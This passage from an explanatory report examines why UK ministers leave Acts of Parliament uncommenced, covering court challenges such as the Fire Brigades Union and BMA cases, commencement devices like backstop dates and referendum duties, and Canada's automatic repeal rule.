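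Ministers first said that the time was not right, then held a consultation, and in March 2018 announced that they would not start section 40 and would seek its repeal. The Media Act 2024 repealed it. Section 40 could not start without a minister's decision, but neighbouring sections of the same Act, which were part of the same political bargain, could. Those sections exposed publishers outside a recognised regulator to punitive damages, and they started automatically in November 2015, one year after the creation of a body to recognise press regulators.

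The Illegal Migration Act 2023 would have required the Home Secretary to arrange the removal of almost anyone who arrived in the country illegally after the Act passed. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had made the Act a priority but never brought this duty into force. It could not make the duty work, because many of those arriving could not be sent home and its plan to send them to Rwanda failed in the Supreme Court in November 2023. Labour, which opposed the policy, took office in July 2024, dropped the Rwanda plan and left the duty uncommenced. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 then repealed it.

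Labour stopped the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 days before it was due to start. The Act strengthened the duties of English universities to protect lawful speech, extended duties to students' unions, set up a complaints scheme and gave people a right to sue. The previous government had made regulations to start most of this on 1 August 2024. On 26 July the new education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, halted commencement and said she would consider options including repeal. She revoked the regulations before they took effect. The government argued that the Act would burden universities and might expose students to harm.

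The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, asked the High Court to review the decision. It argued that a minister given the power to start an Act could not use that power to defeat the Act. The government changed course before the court decided the case. In January 2025 Phillipson announced that she would keep the universities' main duties but ask Parliament to repeal the right to sue and the duties on students' unions. The main duties came into force without the right to sue on 1 August 2025, exactly a year late.

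The lawsuit does not deserve all the credit, because academics had also campaigned for the Act. Phillipson had brought into force only the parts she accepted, leaving out those she wanted repealed. The result was a revised version of the Act that Parliament had not voted on.

### Non-commencement before repeal

The table gives the main dates in the six best-known cases.

| Provision | Royal Assent | Decision not to start | Outcome |
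|---|---|---|---|
| Family Law Act 1996, Part 2 (divorce) | 4 July 1996 | January 2001, after a delay announced in June 1999 | Repealed by an Act of March 2014 |
| Crime and Courts Act 2013, section 40 (press costs) | 25 April 2013 | March 2018 | Repealed by an Act of May 2024 |
| Care Act 2014, section 15 (care cap) | 14 May 2014 | July 2024, after several postponements | Dormant |
| Digital Economy Act 2017, Part 3 (age checks) | 27 April 2017 | October 2019 | Replaced under an Act of October 2023 |
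| Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 | 11 May 2023 | July 2024, partly reversed in January 2025 | Main duties in force from August 2025, without the right to sue |
| Illegal Migration Act 2023, removal duty | 20 July 2023 | July 2024 | Repealed by an Act of December 2025 |

In four of the six cases, the government that decided not to commence the law was from a different party than the one that had passed it. The exceptions are section 40, which the Conservatives had passed in coalition, and the age checks, which they dropped after a change of Prime Minister. In every case the government first held the provision back, and where repeal followed, it took between one and thirteen more years. These are famous disputes, so they are poor evidence of how often new governments hold back their predecessors' laws across the hundreds of Acts with uncommenced provisions. In most of those Acts,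 the uncommenced part is probably a section or two that no party ever fought over.

A new government has good reason to proceed in this order, because refusing to start a provision takes effect at once and needs no vote, whereas repeal needs a bill, time in both Houses and a public argument. Nathan noticed that the 1997 report often referred to the possibility of repeal and the lack of an opportunity for it. Leaving a provision in place also keeps it available if the government changes its mind. A government that inherited a superintelligence ban it disliked, and that was not yet in force, could likewise leave it uncommenced without asking Parliament.

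Some governments do repeal uncommenced provisions they inherit. Oxford University Press' *Timeline of recent legislation* lists the repeal of provisions, never in force, that would have allowed trials without a jury in complex fraud cases. Labour had passed them in 2003, and the coalition repealed them in 2012. But repeal can take decades, even after a minister has firmly promised it. In November 1996 a minister told the Lords that the government would not commence sections 85 to 87 of the Arbitration Act 1996, which set special rules for domestic disputes, and would soon lay an order to repeal them (Hansard (1996)). Parliament repealed them in the Arbitration Act 2025.

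## Can a court make ministers bring an Act into force?

People who want an uncommenced provision brought into force can challenge the minister by judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has used its powers lawfully, not whether its decision was wise. A claimant who wins may get a declaration that the body broke the law, an order cancelling its decision or, less often, a mandatory order telling it to act.

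If an Act provides only that a minister "may" appoint a day, the courts will not order the minister to appoint one. They do require the minister to keep the question under review, but the minister can meet this duty by doing very little. A claimant has a better chance when Parliament has put a date in the Act.

### The criminal injuries scheme

The leading case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1995), usually known as the Fire Brigades Union case. Five judges, known as Law Lords, heard the appeal in the House of Lords, which was then the country's highest court as well as a chamber of Parliament. The Supreme Court took over the House's judicial work in 2009.

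The dispute was about compensation for victims of violent crime. From 1964 the government paid it under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds without an Act of Parliament and that ministers now exercise. Parliament voted the money each year, but victims had no legal right to it. A board of senior lawyers assessed each claim much as a court assesses damages, so a badly injured person could recover lost earnings as well as a sum for pain and suffering. The scheme cost £400,000 in its first year and more than £35 million a year by 1984.

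A royal commission recommended in 1978 that Parliament put the scheme into an Act. Parliament did so in sections 108 to 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, which kept the same basis for payments and gave victims a right to them. Section 171(1) provided that the Act "shall come into force" on a day of the Home Secretary's choosing, which he "may" fix by making an order. Section 171 took effect on 29 July 1988, the day of Royal Assent. Over the next few years ministers brought almost all of the Act into force except the compensation scheme. At first they held it back because the board, which had a heavy workload, had asked for a delay.

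The government later decided that the country could not afford the scheme. In December 1993 it announced in a White Paper, a statement of government policy, that the 1988 provisions "will not now be implemented" and that it would have them repealed when an opportunity arose. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, then used the prerogative to set up a cheaper "tariff" scheme from 1 April 1994, which paid a fixed sum for each type of injury and nothing separate for lost earnings. The government expected the tariff scheme to cost about £225 million a year by 2000–01, compared with £550 million if nothing changed. It argued that victims would find the tariff easier to understand and would be paid sooner.

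The Fire Brigades Union went to court with other unions whose members risked assault at work, including nurses, teachers and prison officers. They asked the court to declare the tariff scheme unlawful and to order Howard to bring sections 108 to 117 into force.

### How the judges voted

The Law Lords had to decide whether section 171(1) obliged the Home Secretary to start the 1988 scheme, and whether he could lawfully set up a different scheme while Parliament's was still on the statute book. All five refused to order commencement. By three to two, they held that his tariff scheme was unlawful.

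| Judge | Did the Home Secretary have to start the 1988 scheme? | Was the tariff scheme lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Browne-Wilkinson | No, but he had to keep the question under review | No, because he could not defeat the purpose of his own power |
| Lord Nicholls | No, but he had to keep the question under review | No, because it left no realistic prospect of starting the 1988 scheme |
| Lord Lloyd | He could choose when, but not whether; no order | No, because he had renounced his power to start the 1988 scheme |
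| Lord Mustill | No, but he had to keep the question under review | Yes, because a later minister could still reverse it |
| Lord Keith | No, and he owed the review duty only to Parliament | Yes, because the prerogative was unaffected |

The unions argued that the Home Secretary could decide when to start the scheme but not whether to start it. The government's counsel argued that the Home Secretary had complete freedom over both. Lord Browne-Wilkinson rejected both positions.

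He found nothing in the Act to suggest that a time would come when the minister had to start the scheme, however much circumstances had changed. Section 171(1) also covered new extradition rules, for example, which a later treaty might make unsuitable. Parliament could create such a duty when it wanted to, as in the Domestic Violence and Matrimonial Proceedings Act 1976, which required the Lord Chancellor to start any provisions not yet in force on 1 April 1977. Lord Browne-Wilkinson also thought that a court ordering a minister to bring an Act into force would come "dangerously close" to making legislation itself.

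Complete freedom seemed just as wrong to him, because both Houses would then have taken a bill through all its stages merely to let ministers decide whether it should become law. He concluded that Parliament had given the Home Secretary the power so that the provisions would come into force when appropriate, unless a later change of circumstances made that inappropriate.

Because of this purpose, Howard had to consider from time to time whether to start the scheme, and he could not give up the power to do so, for himself or his successors. The announcement that the government would not implement the scheme was therefore unlawful. A minister also could not bring about a change of circumstances and then rely on it as a reason not to commence. In Lord Browne-Wilkinson's view, Howard had done this by setting up a permanent rival to Parliament's scheme.

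The government had a reasonable technical argument that sections 108 to 117 had not displaced the prerogative. Since 1920 the courts had held that ministers cannot use the prerogative to do something that an Act already covers, but these sections were not in force. Lord Browne-Wilkinson agreed, though he did not accept that ministers could use the prerogative as if the sections did not exist. He imagined an Act that started the compensation scheme exactly one year after Royal Assent. Ministers would still have the prerogative during that year, but using it to replace the old scheme with a different one would plainly be improper. He thought the same applied when the minister was to choose the day.

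This comparison is the weakest part of his reasoning. A fixed date is certain to arrive, but a minister with a commencement power may have good reasons to keep postponing commencement. Lord Nicholls avoided the problem by looking at the practical effect. He accepted that Howard could take cost into account and leave the 1988 scheme uncommenced for the time being. He also saw no point in ordering Howard to reconsider, because the decision would obviously be the same. But the tariff scheme was "an alternative, not a stopgap". Once the old board had closed and a new authority had replaced it, starting the 1988 scheme would be very difficult, if not impossible. Howard had to ask Parliament to repeal the sections before making such a change.

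Lord Lloyd came closest to agreeing with the unions. He wrote that sections not yet in force create no enforceable rights but still record what Parliament intended. He thought Howard broke the law by renouncing the scheme, but he did not think Howard's predecessors had misused their power by delaying it for four years. He mentioned the Easter Act as an example of the many provisions that ministers had never brought into force.

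### The case for leaving it to Parliament

Lord Keith considered when to bring an Act into force a political and administrative decision that no court should review. He accepted that Howard, as Home Secretary, had to keep commencement under review, but thought Howard owed this duty to Parliament and not to the public, so only Parliament could call him to account if he had failed in it.

Lord Mustill reasoned that if people could sue over a failure to appoint a day, they could challenge every uncommenced provision at any time, and judges would have to reassess each one as costs and policies changed. He doubted that Parliament had wanted courts to make such assessments when it had its own ways of controlling ministers. He also noted that a minister who defied a mandatory order could in theory go to prison, and he did not believe that Parliament had meant to expose ministers to that by writing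 that they "may" appoint a day.

He defended the tariff scheme by arguing that the Home Secretary had to do something about victims in the meantime. If the minister could lawfully leave the 1988 scheme uncommenced because it was too expensive, he reasoned, it would be absurd to make him go on paying just as much under the prerogative. He added that a later Home Secretary could still abolish the tariff and start the 1988 scheme. Lord Lloyd called this "little short of fanciful", and on the facts he was surely right, because the government had said that it would seek repeal and was closing the body with the necessary expertise.

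Lord Mustill pointed out that Parliament had voted money for the tariff scheme in 1994, and found it strange to call it an abuse to spend the money on what Parliament had voted it for. Leigh (1995), in *The Prerogative, Legislative Power, and the Democratic Deficit*, adds that an amendment to a criminal justice bill that year would have forced the government to start the 1988 scheme, but it failed. It is therefore hard to argue that Howard was defying the Parliament of the day. But the government could have used the same bill to repeal sections 108 to 117, and did not. The majority's ruling required little more of ministers than putting the scheme's repeal to a vote if they wanted to abandon it.

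### What the unions won

Parliament repealed sections 108 to 117 within months, through the Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995, which received Royal Assent that November. The Act authorised a new tariff scheme and provided for extra payments for lost earnings in some cases, which the 1994 tariff had left out. The unions had stopped an unlawful scheme and forced the government to go back to Parliament, but no victim ever received a payment under the 1988 provisions.

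Leigh thought the judges had reached the right result for the wrong reasons. In his view the case depended on a careless sentence in a White Paper, and no senior official would let a minister make that mistake again. A government could call its substitute scheme temporary and carry on. He also saw little real difference between renouncing a power and never using it. Nobody had announced that the Easter Act had been abandoned, but he doubted that anyone in Whitehall was reviewing it.

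The White Paper mattered less than this suggests, because Lord Nicholls also relied on the closure of the old board. Leigh's wider point is still good. Most ministers who leave a provision uncommenced put nothing in its place, so a court has nothing to strike down.

His alternative was for a court to order commencement but suspend the order long enough for the government to ask Parliament to repeal the provisions. If Parliament refused, the court would only be enforcing what Parliament wanted. This is a good answer to the complaint that judges would be making law, since Parliament has already passed the provisions and would keep the last word. It does not deal with Lord Mustill's worry about timing. Judges would still have to decide when a delay had become too long, and ministers have held provisions back for reasons as different as money, new treaties and unfinished computer systems.

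### Soldiers and unfair dismissal

In 2022 the High Court had to decide how much the review duty requires of a minister who does not renounce anything. Most employees can complain to an employment tribunal about unfair dismissal, but members of the armed forces cannot. Parliament provided for them to have this right in a 1993 Act, but ministers never brought the relevant section into force. Parliament tried again in section 192 of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Until a minister appoints a day for the full version to start, a "transitory" version applies, which excludes the armed forces. That version had been in force for more than 25 years when the case reached court.

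Glynn Evans, a doctor who left the Army Reserve in 2019, wanted to claim unfair dismissal. In January 2020 he and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, began a judicial review. The Ministry of Defence replied that it was already reviewing the forces' internal complaints system and would consider section 192 in that review. In July a judge refused to let the claim go ahead, because the coming review had made it academic. But she awarded the claimants their costs, since the ministry had not offered this in the letters before the claim.

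Officials sent their advice that November, and the minister accepted it. He decided not to start section 192 "at this time", because improving the complaints system was more urgent, but he also decided not to repeal it. He noted that the decision was not permanent, and noted a recommendation for a fuller review once the reforms were established. This was almost the reverse of the 1993 White Paper, and it shows how easily a department can avoid Howard's mistake.

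The claimants sued again in April 2021, though Evans later withdrew. The judge was Bourne (2022), in *British Medical Association v Secretary of State for Defence*. He had to work out what the Law Lords had agreed on in 1995, which was not easy because their five speeches barely refer to one another. He drew two binding principles from them:

1. A power to appoint a day does not create a duty to appoint one that a court can enforce by a mandatory order.
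2. The power does create a duty to consider commencement from time to time, until a minister starts the provision or Parliament repeals it.

The 1995 case did not settle how closely a court should examine a decision to wait. The ministry accepted that a court could review the decision but argued for restraint, and Bourne agreed that any review should have a "light touch". The Act provided only that the minister "may" appoint a day, and a minister could have many practical or political reasons for waiting. Section 192 also left ministers policy choices about which employment rights to give the forces and whether soldiers must use the internal complaints system first.

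In practice, a minister acting in good faith can choose which factors to consider and how much weight to give them. A court could intervene if a minister acted in bad faith or, as in 1995, gave up the power altogether. Otherwise, it will intervene only if the result is irrational, a test that few claimants meet.

The BMA lost on all four of its grounds.

| The BMA's argument | Bourne's answer |
|---|---|
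| The minister gave commencement only provisional and partial consideration | The law does not require full consideration, and he could decide when to look at it next |
| He wrongly believed that the forces had no statutory complaints system before 2008 | The advice was clumsy but probably did not mislead him, and the point did not affect his decision |
| He relied on irrelevant factors and ignored relevant ones | Some of the advice was unconvincing or wrong, but it was rational to wait for the reforms |
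| He did not find out enough about the costs of tribunal claims and internal complaints | He was postponing the choice between the two systems, so he did not need to compare their costs |

The BMA's most substantial complaint was about the quality of the review. Its barrister said that no minister had properly considered section 192 in the 24 years since Parliament passed it. When one did, the officials' advice left most of the difficult questions for a later review. She argued that the minister should have asked whether anything had happened since 1996 that justified not starting the section. This follows naturally from Lord Browne-Wilkinson's speech, which said ministers were to commence a provision when appropriate unless circumstances changed. Bourne rejected the argument, holding that the minister only had a duty to consider from time to time whether to start the section.

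On that reading, the review duty is very weak. A minister can satisfy it by deciding to look again later, and nothing in the judgment prevents a series of ministers from doing the same, as long as each has a rational explanation. Nor does the duty guarantee that the next review will be thorough. The Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court could take a stricter view, since a High Court judgment does not bind them. A court might also apply slightly closer scrutiny if a provision left ministers only the date to decide, because the policy choices involved in section 192 were one reason the High Court's scrutiny was light.

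The barrister Lewis (2022), in *The justiciability of legislative commencement decisions*, concludes that courts can review these decisions but that anyone challenging one faces an "uphill struggle". That seems fair, though the BMA had recovered the costs of its first claim, and the officials' advice named that claim as the issue the minister had to deal with. A lawsuit may prompt a minister to consider a provision that the department has neglected, even if it cannot change what the minister decides.

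### Challenges to an outright refusal

Some ministers still say openly that they are dropping a provision, which brings them closer to Howard's position. After the government abandoned the age checks for pornography sites in the Digital Economy Act 2017, Ioannis Dekas and Ava Vakil challenged the decision, according to Valencia's *Gov to face legal challenge brought by Christian father and student*. They argued that the government had failed to introduce checks that Parliament had legislated for. CARE's *Legal challenge alleging govt failed kids by refusing to enforce porn safeguards* (2021) reports that the High Court gave permission for a judicial review that November, which means only that a judge considered the claim arguable. As with criminal injuries compensation, Parliament later passed a replacement scheme.

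A claimant has a better case when ministers refuse outright to bring an Act into force than when they postpone it. But the government can respond by legislating again or by changing its decision before the court rules, as it did with the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023.

### When Parliament sets a date

The result was different in Scotland, where the Act had a deadline. Reed (2012) wrote the judgment in *RM (AP) v The Scottish Ministers*, and the other four Supreme Court judges agreed with it.

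The Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003 let detained patients ask a tribunal to declare that their hospital was holding them under excessive security. Ministers could choose the start date for most of the Act, but the Scottish Parliament gave the chapter containing this right a backstop date, on which it would start even if no minister had commenced it. The chapter "shall come into force on 1st May 2006" unless ministers picked an earlier day. A member had proposed the backstop as an amendment, and the deputy health minister accepted it as a guarantee that patients would have the new rights by then.

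The chapter came into force on 1 May 2006, and patients in high-security state hospitals could apply. For patients elsewhere, section 268 gave the right to apply only to a "qualifying patient" in a "qualifying hospital". Ministers were to define both terms in regulations but never did. They acknowledged in guidance to health boards and others that these sections would in effect not come into force.

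RM had been a patient in Leverndale Hospital since 1995. He was in a low-security ward and wanted to move to an open one, but without regulations he could not apply to the tribunal. Two Scottish courts rejected his claim. They reasoned that section 268 gave nobody rights until ministers defined who qualified, so ministers had no duty to make the regulations. Reed pointed out that this was circular, because the only reason nobody had rights was that ministers had not made the regulations.

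He accepted the ministers' argument that a provision can be in force without working in practice. But he held that when Parliament fixes a start date, it normally intends the provision to work from that date. By choosing the date, Parliament had decided how much time officials needed to prepare. Parliament also knows that ministers sometimes don't bring provisions into force, which is one reason it sets dates.

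Reed then applied a long-standing rule that ministers must not use a discretionary power to frustrate the purpose of the Act that gave it to them. The Scottish Ministers could choose what the regulations contained, within reason, but they had to make them by 1 May 2006. The court declared that their failure to do so had been unlawful since that date. RM had a sufficient interest to bring the case because he was a detained patient who might benefit from the regulations. He did not have to show that the ministers had violated a right he already held.

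The power to make regulations was discretionary, like Howard's power to appoint a day, but the fixed deadline turned it into a duty. This matters for any Act that starts on time but depends on further rules, as a superintelligence ban might if it left ministers to define the systems it covered.

RM won his case but did not get an appeal. His lawyer accepted that the court could not properly order ministers to put regulations before the Scottish Parliament, because ministers could instead ask Parliament to amend or repeal the section. After the judgment, ministers consulted the public, as the Scottish Government's *Consultation in relation to section 268 appeals against conditions of excessive security* records. The regulations they made in 2015 covered medium-security units, so patients in low security, like RM, still could not appeal.

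### When ministers ignore a declaration

A declaration states what the law requires but does not order anyone to do it. Ministers usually comply, but a long dispute in Northern Ireland shows what can happen when they do not. The dispute concerns a provision that has been in force since 2007, not commencement. According to Irish Legal News' *NI High Court*, section 28D of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 provides that the Executive Committee, the devolved cabinet, "shall adopt" an Irish language strategy. That duty is much clearer than anything in a normal commencement power.

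The High Court declared in 2017 that the Executive had broken this duty, and did so again in 2022, when the judge declined to make a mandatory order. The Executive still had no strategy when the campaign group Conradh na Gaeilge brought a third claim. In August 2026 the judge in that case wrote that the repeated failure could be seen as an affront to the rule of law (McAlinden, 2026, *In the Matter of an Application by Conradh na Gaeilge*). Northern Ireland is an extreme example, because its power-sharing government had collapsed in 2022 and did not return until 2024, and its two leaders could not agree on how to respond to the lawsuit.

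McAlinden also cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that may help claimants in future. It requires a public body that has clearly failed to perform a statutory duty to explain why the court should not make a mandatory order against it. A minister who missed an express deadline for commencing an Act could have to do the same. In the 1995 case, Lord Nicholls left this possibility open by saying that clearer language might justify an order. The concession by RM's lawyer favours ministers, who could always reply that Parliament might prefer to repeal the provision.

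### What a claimant can and cannot obtain

A person or group with a sufficient interest in an uncommenced provision can obtain:

- a ruling that the minister must consider from time to time whether to start it
- a declaration that the minister acted unlawfully by giving up the power to start it, although a judge may see no point in granting one if the minister agrees to keep it under review
- a ruling against a permanent substitute, made under the prerogative, that would leave no realistic chance of starting it
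- an order cancelling a decision not to start it, if the minister acted irrationally or in bad faith
- a declaration that ministers acted unlawfully, if Parliament set a start date and they failed to make the regulations needed for the provision to work
- possibly a mandatory order, if the Act clearly requires the minister to start the provision by a certain date and the minister has not done so

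The claimant cannot obtain:

- an order to appoint a day, if the Act provides only that the minister "may" do so
- any payment or right that the provision would have given them if it were in force
- a full review, or an explanation of what has changed since Parliament passed the Act
- protection against repeal, even after winning in court

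## How can Parliament stop an Act from lying unused?

Claimants do best in court when the Act itself contains a date, as the Scottish mental health Act did. Anyone who wants a law brought into force therefore has most influence while it is still a bill, when Parliament can decide what happens if ministers do nothing. Under an ordinary commencement power, the provision stays out of force. But the commencement clause can instead bring the provision into force automatically, make it lapse, or oblige a minister to act once a stated event has happened.

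| Device | If ministers do nothing | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commencement power | The provision stays uncommenced | Cap on care charges, 2014 | Never started |
| Duty after a stated event | Ministers break the law | Referendum on the voting system, 2011 | Repeal order nine weeks after a No vote |
| Backstop date | The provision starts | Assisted dying bill, four years | The bill ran out of time in April 2026 |
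| Expiry clause | The provision lapses | Electronic Communications Act 2000, five years | An unneeded regulatory scheme lapsed |
| General repeal rule | The provision lapses unless one House votes to keep it | Canada's Statutes Repeal Act | Senate kept 20 of 28 listed items in 2025 |

### Duties that follow a referendum

The Scotland Act 1978 would have created an elected assembly in Edinburgh. James Callaghan's Labour government could get it through Parliament only by attaching a referendum, and George Cunningham, a Labour backbencher, persuaded MPs to add what became known as the 40 per cent rule. The Earl of Mansfield, a Scottish Office minister, explained in Hansard (1979) that if fewer than 40 per cent of eligible voters said Yes, the Secretary of State for Scotland "shall lay before Parliament the draft" of an order repealing the Act. Callaghan's ministers had opposed the rule. One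 of them called it "quite a stiff hurdle" in a July 1978 debate in Hansard, but predicted that Scotland would clear it.

On 1 March 1979, 51.6% of those who voted said Yes. They were only 32.85% of the electorate, so the rule applied, and the government laid the draft repeal order on 22 March. Callaghan would not set a date for a vote on it and proposed talks between the parties. On 28 March he lost a vote of confidence, and the Conservatives won the next election. On 20 June George Younger, the new Scottish Secretary, asked the Commons to approve the draft his opponents had laid (Hansard, 1979). Both Houses approved it, and HMSO's *The Scotland act, 1978 (repeal) order, 1979* (1979) took effect on 26 July.

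The rule forced Callaghan's reluctant government to lay a draft repeal order, but not to hold a vote on it, and Parliament was free to reject it. If Labour had stayed in office, the Act might have remained on the statute book for years without anyone moving the order.

The rule also required someone to work out how many people were entitled to vote. Younger mentioned that his predecessor's calculation had drawn criticism, though the Yes vote had fallen so far short that the details no longer mattered. If the result had been closer, those details could have determined whether the duty arose.

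Parliament used tighter wording for the 2011 referendum on the alternative vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates. Under section 8 of the Parliamentary Voting System and Constituencies Act 2011, the minister "must make an order bringing into force" the new system after a Yes vote, and otherwise "must make an order repealing" it. Section 8 requires no vote in Parliament between the result and the order, and has no equivalent of the 40 per cent rule. The Lords had wanted the result to bind ministers only if turnout reached 40 per cent, but gave way on the day the bill became law, according to UK Parliament's *'Alternative Vote' Bill passed into law* (2011).

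No won by 68% to 32%. Nine weeks later, on 7 July, Nick Clegg, the Lord President of the Council, made the repeal order. According to its text, he did so "in performance of the obligation" in section 8. His party, the Liberal Democrats, had campaigned for a Yes vote. Section 8 set no deadline for the repeal, but it left him no choice about the outcome, and he had little to gain from delay.

A Yes vote would have been a harder test. According to the official notes to the 2011 Act, the alternative vote had to start on the same day as the new constituencies, and the boundary commissions were due to report by the end of September 2013. Parliament postponed that review early in 2013, after the Liberal Democrats and Conservatives fell out over House of Lords reform, and no election used new boundaries until 2024. The Liberal Democrats would probably have behaved differently if the alternative vote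 had depended on the review. Even so, voters could have approved the alternative vote and then waited many years for it, because a clause that requires two events cannot take effect until both have happened.

### A backstop date for assisted dying

A backstop date is simpler, because nobody has to judge whether anything has happened. It became a point of dispute in the debate over the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would let some terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, and the government stayed neutral.

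Leadbeater first proposed that the service should be available within two years of the Act passing. During the committee stage the bill gained a commission and expert panels to examine each case, and many people doubted that these could be ready in time. She therefore extended the limit to four years. UnHerd reported that this could mean no assisted deaths in England until at least 2029, and her supporters were unhappy with the wait.

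On 13 June 2025, MPs debated amendments to shorten or remove the four-year deadline for starting the service. Tom Gordon, a Liberal Democrat who had sat on the bill's committee, proposed three years instead (Hansard, 2025). Adam Jogee, a Labour MP, wanted to remove the automatic start in England, and more than 60 colleagues signed his amendment. He objected that the service would begin after four years however little progress officials had made on supplying the drugs, training the panels or preparing the health service (Hansard, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate*). He feared that an "arbitrary deadline" could cause deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

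His argument deserves weight, because a mistake in this service could not be put right afterwards. But his amendment set no later date instead. Ministers who had never promised assisted dying would have decided when it began, and a later government opposed to it could have kept it from ever starting, as governments did with the cap on care charges. For a private member's bill, a backstop date may be the only protection against that.

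The bill went to the Lords that month with the four-year limit still in it, but peers never finished the committee stage. On 24 April 2026, the last day set aside for it, Lord Falconer, its sponsor in the Lords, said it had failed "not on its merits but as a result of procedural wrangling" (Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026)). Supporters reintroduced it in the next session, as the Institute for Government describes. Some suggested using the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons pass a bill without the Lords' consent, though nobody has ever used them for a private member's bill.

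When an Australian federal Act leaves its start date to the government, it normally provides that anything not in force six months after Royal Assent starts the next day. Drafters can choose automatic repeal instead, and ministers are expected to explain a longer period. The Australian Senate also requires a yearly list of provisions not yet in force, with reasons and a timetable. New Zealand Acts that leave the date to an Order in Council often set a final date for whatever remains. In both countries drafters have to provide for delay in each bill, whereas Canada has a single rule that covers old and new Acts.

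### Canada's yearly clear-out

In 2001 a constituent asked Tommy Banks, a Canadian senator, why an Act creating a heritage languages institute had never come into force. Banks discovered several more Acts in the same position. It took him seven years and a series of bills to get a remedy through Parliament. Department of Justice Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2008) contains the result, which works in three steps:

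1. Early each year, the Minister of Justice gives both Houses a list of every Act or provision that received Royal Assent at least nine years before the previous 31 December, is still not in force and is waiting for the government to fix a date.
2. During the year, ministers can bring a listed item into force, or either House can vote to keep it.
3. Anything left on 31 December is repealed automatically.

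An item therefore first faces repeal between ten and eleven years after Royal Assent. A vote to keep it lasts one year, and then the item goes back on the list. The rule does not apply to Acts that contain their own start date.

Canada's repeal process removed many unused provisions at first, but most items on recent lists were carried over from the year before. The first published list of repeals, in February 2012, named 32 Acts, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *Statutes Repeal Act (Canada)*. Slaw's *More Unproclaimed Federal Legislation Dies* (2013) counted another twenty Acts or parts of Acts that lapsed at the end of 2012. Department of Justice Canada's *2025 Annual Report Statutes Repeal Act* (2025) listed 28 items, of which 21 had also been on the 2024 list. In December 2025 the Senate voted to keep one whole Act and parts of 19 others, while ministers let parts of seven Acts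 lapse. Seventeen of the twenty that were kept, including the Contraventions Act of 1992, reappeared among the 18 items in Department of Justice Canada's *2026 Annual Report Statutes Repeal Act* (2026).

So the items now on the list are normally kept, and the annual vote attracts little opposition. The Senate adopted the December 2025 motion by simple agreement, five days after opening the debate.

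Canadian departments do at least have to give reasons. Until 2023 the Senate usually adopted the government's list without sending it to a committee. Now officials from each department explain their items to senators. In its *Second Report* (2025), the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs asked for plain-language reasons and a timeline for every item. It also asked for a progress report within six months on a section about immigration and marriage that was passed in 2015 but still not in force. No British minister has to answer such questions regularly.

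The only whole Act that the Senate saved from repeal in 2025 was the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act of 1998, which cannot come into force until other countries have signed or ratified the treaty. "We are simply waiting on others," the senator who moved the motion said in Senate of Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2025). A law that depends on foreign governments can survive a general repeal rule, but only if somebody in one House acts to save it every year. A government that had lost interest could let it be repealed without introducing a bill.

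New Brunswick adopted nearly the same rule in its own *Statute Repeal Act* (2012).

### Lord Norton's proposals

Lord Norton of Louth has pressed for a time limit for bringing Acts into force in Britain since 2000, when he chaired a commission on strengthening Parliament for the Conservative leader, William Hague. The idea, taken from a bill that Viscount Cranborne had introduced the year before, was that any section not in force within five years of Royal Assent would cease to have effect. The commission thought this would shorten the statute book and make ministers more careful about what they asked Parliament to pass.

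Norton raised it again in the Lords in November 2013. He blamed Parliament as much as governments, because members rarely look at the commencement clause at the end of a bill. Speakers from both main parties agreed with him in the debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. Baroness Royall, for Labour, repeated a story about an MP who dismissed a Lords amendment because ministers "won't implement it anyway". Lord Brooke compared the five-year limit to planning permission, which lapses if the owner does not build. Lord Cormack wanted anything not commenced by the end of a Parliament to lapse, and a joint committee to examine commencement orders.

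Lord Gardiner replied that the government had no precise plans for reform. He agreed that provisions should not sit uncommenced for long periods, but said that only a very small proportion of legislation was still not in force after two or three years. He thought a fixed period would be arbitrary and might destroy a useful law because officials had not settled the details in time. He also objected that Cormack's version would make it hard to legislate in the last part of any Parliament, which Cormack said would be very good. Gardiner preferred to decide on expiry clauses case by case. He also pointed to two existing checks. Governments publish an assessment of each Act three to five years after it passes, including the reasons for leaving anything uncommenced, and the Law Commission prepares bills to repeal obsolete law.

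Gardiner was right about Cormack's rule, which would have cancelled the uncommenced parts of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act when Parliament was dissolved in May 2024, two months before the date ministers had set for most of them to start. But the existing checks are weaker than he suggested. A single assessment within five years is too early to cover a delay of twenty years, and a repeal bill removes unused provisions without making anyone explain why they were never brought into force.

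The five-year limit has a different flaw. It puts pressure on a minister who wants a provision but might otherwise delay it, while a minister who dislikes the provision can simply wait for it to lapse. Under Norton's rule the care cap would have lapsed in May 2019, and Boris Johnson's government would have needed a new Act to revive it in 2021. That would have tidied the statute book without helping people facing large care bills. A time limit helps opponents of an Act unless the Act comes into force automatically when the limit expires.

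In a recent article, Norton made three proposals, which the Hansard Society summarised in July 2026. Bills would put their commencement clauses at the beginning, where members would notice them. Ministers would report regularly on uncommenced provisions and explain long delays. Commencement powers would have a time limit. Moving the clause would have no drawbacks, and it might encourage members to ask for a backstop date before the bill passes. Regular reports would fix the worst failing of the present system, that departments can forget which provisions they have not commenced. Canada's experience suggests that reports work better when there is a consequence for not acting on them.

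### When the date arrives before the systems do

The main objection to backstop dates, which Gardiner and Jogee shared, is that Parliament cannot know years in advance when a complicated law will be ready. The objection is strongest for a law that creates a service. Starting the care cap without trained assessors or working computer systems would have left councils with legal duties they could not perform. The Scottish patients' right of appeal started on time but without the regulations it needed.

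But readiness is largely up to ministers. They decide whether to hire staff, write regulations and set aside money, and they have less reason to do so when delay has no consequences. No deadline made anyone set up the working group on charity collections, for example. A backstop date would give officials a reason to use their existing powers under section 13 of the Interpretation Act to prepare for an Act's start.

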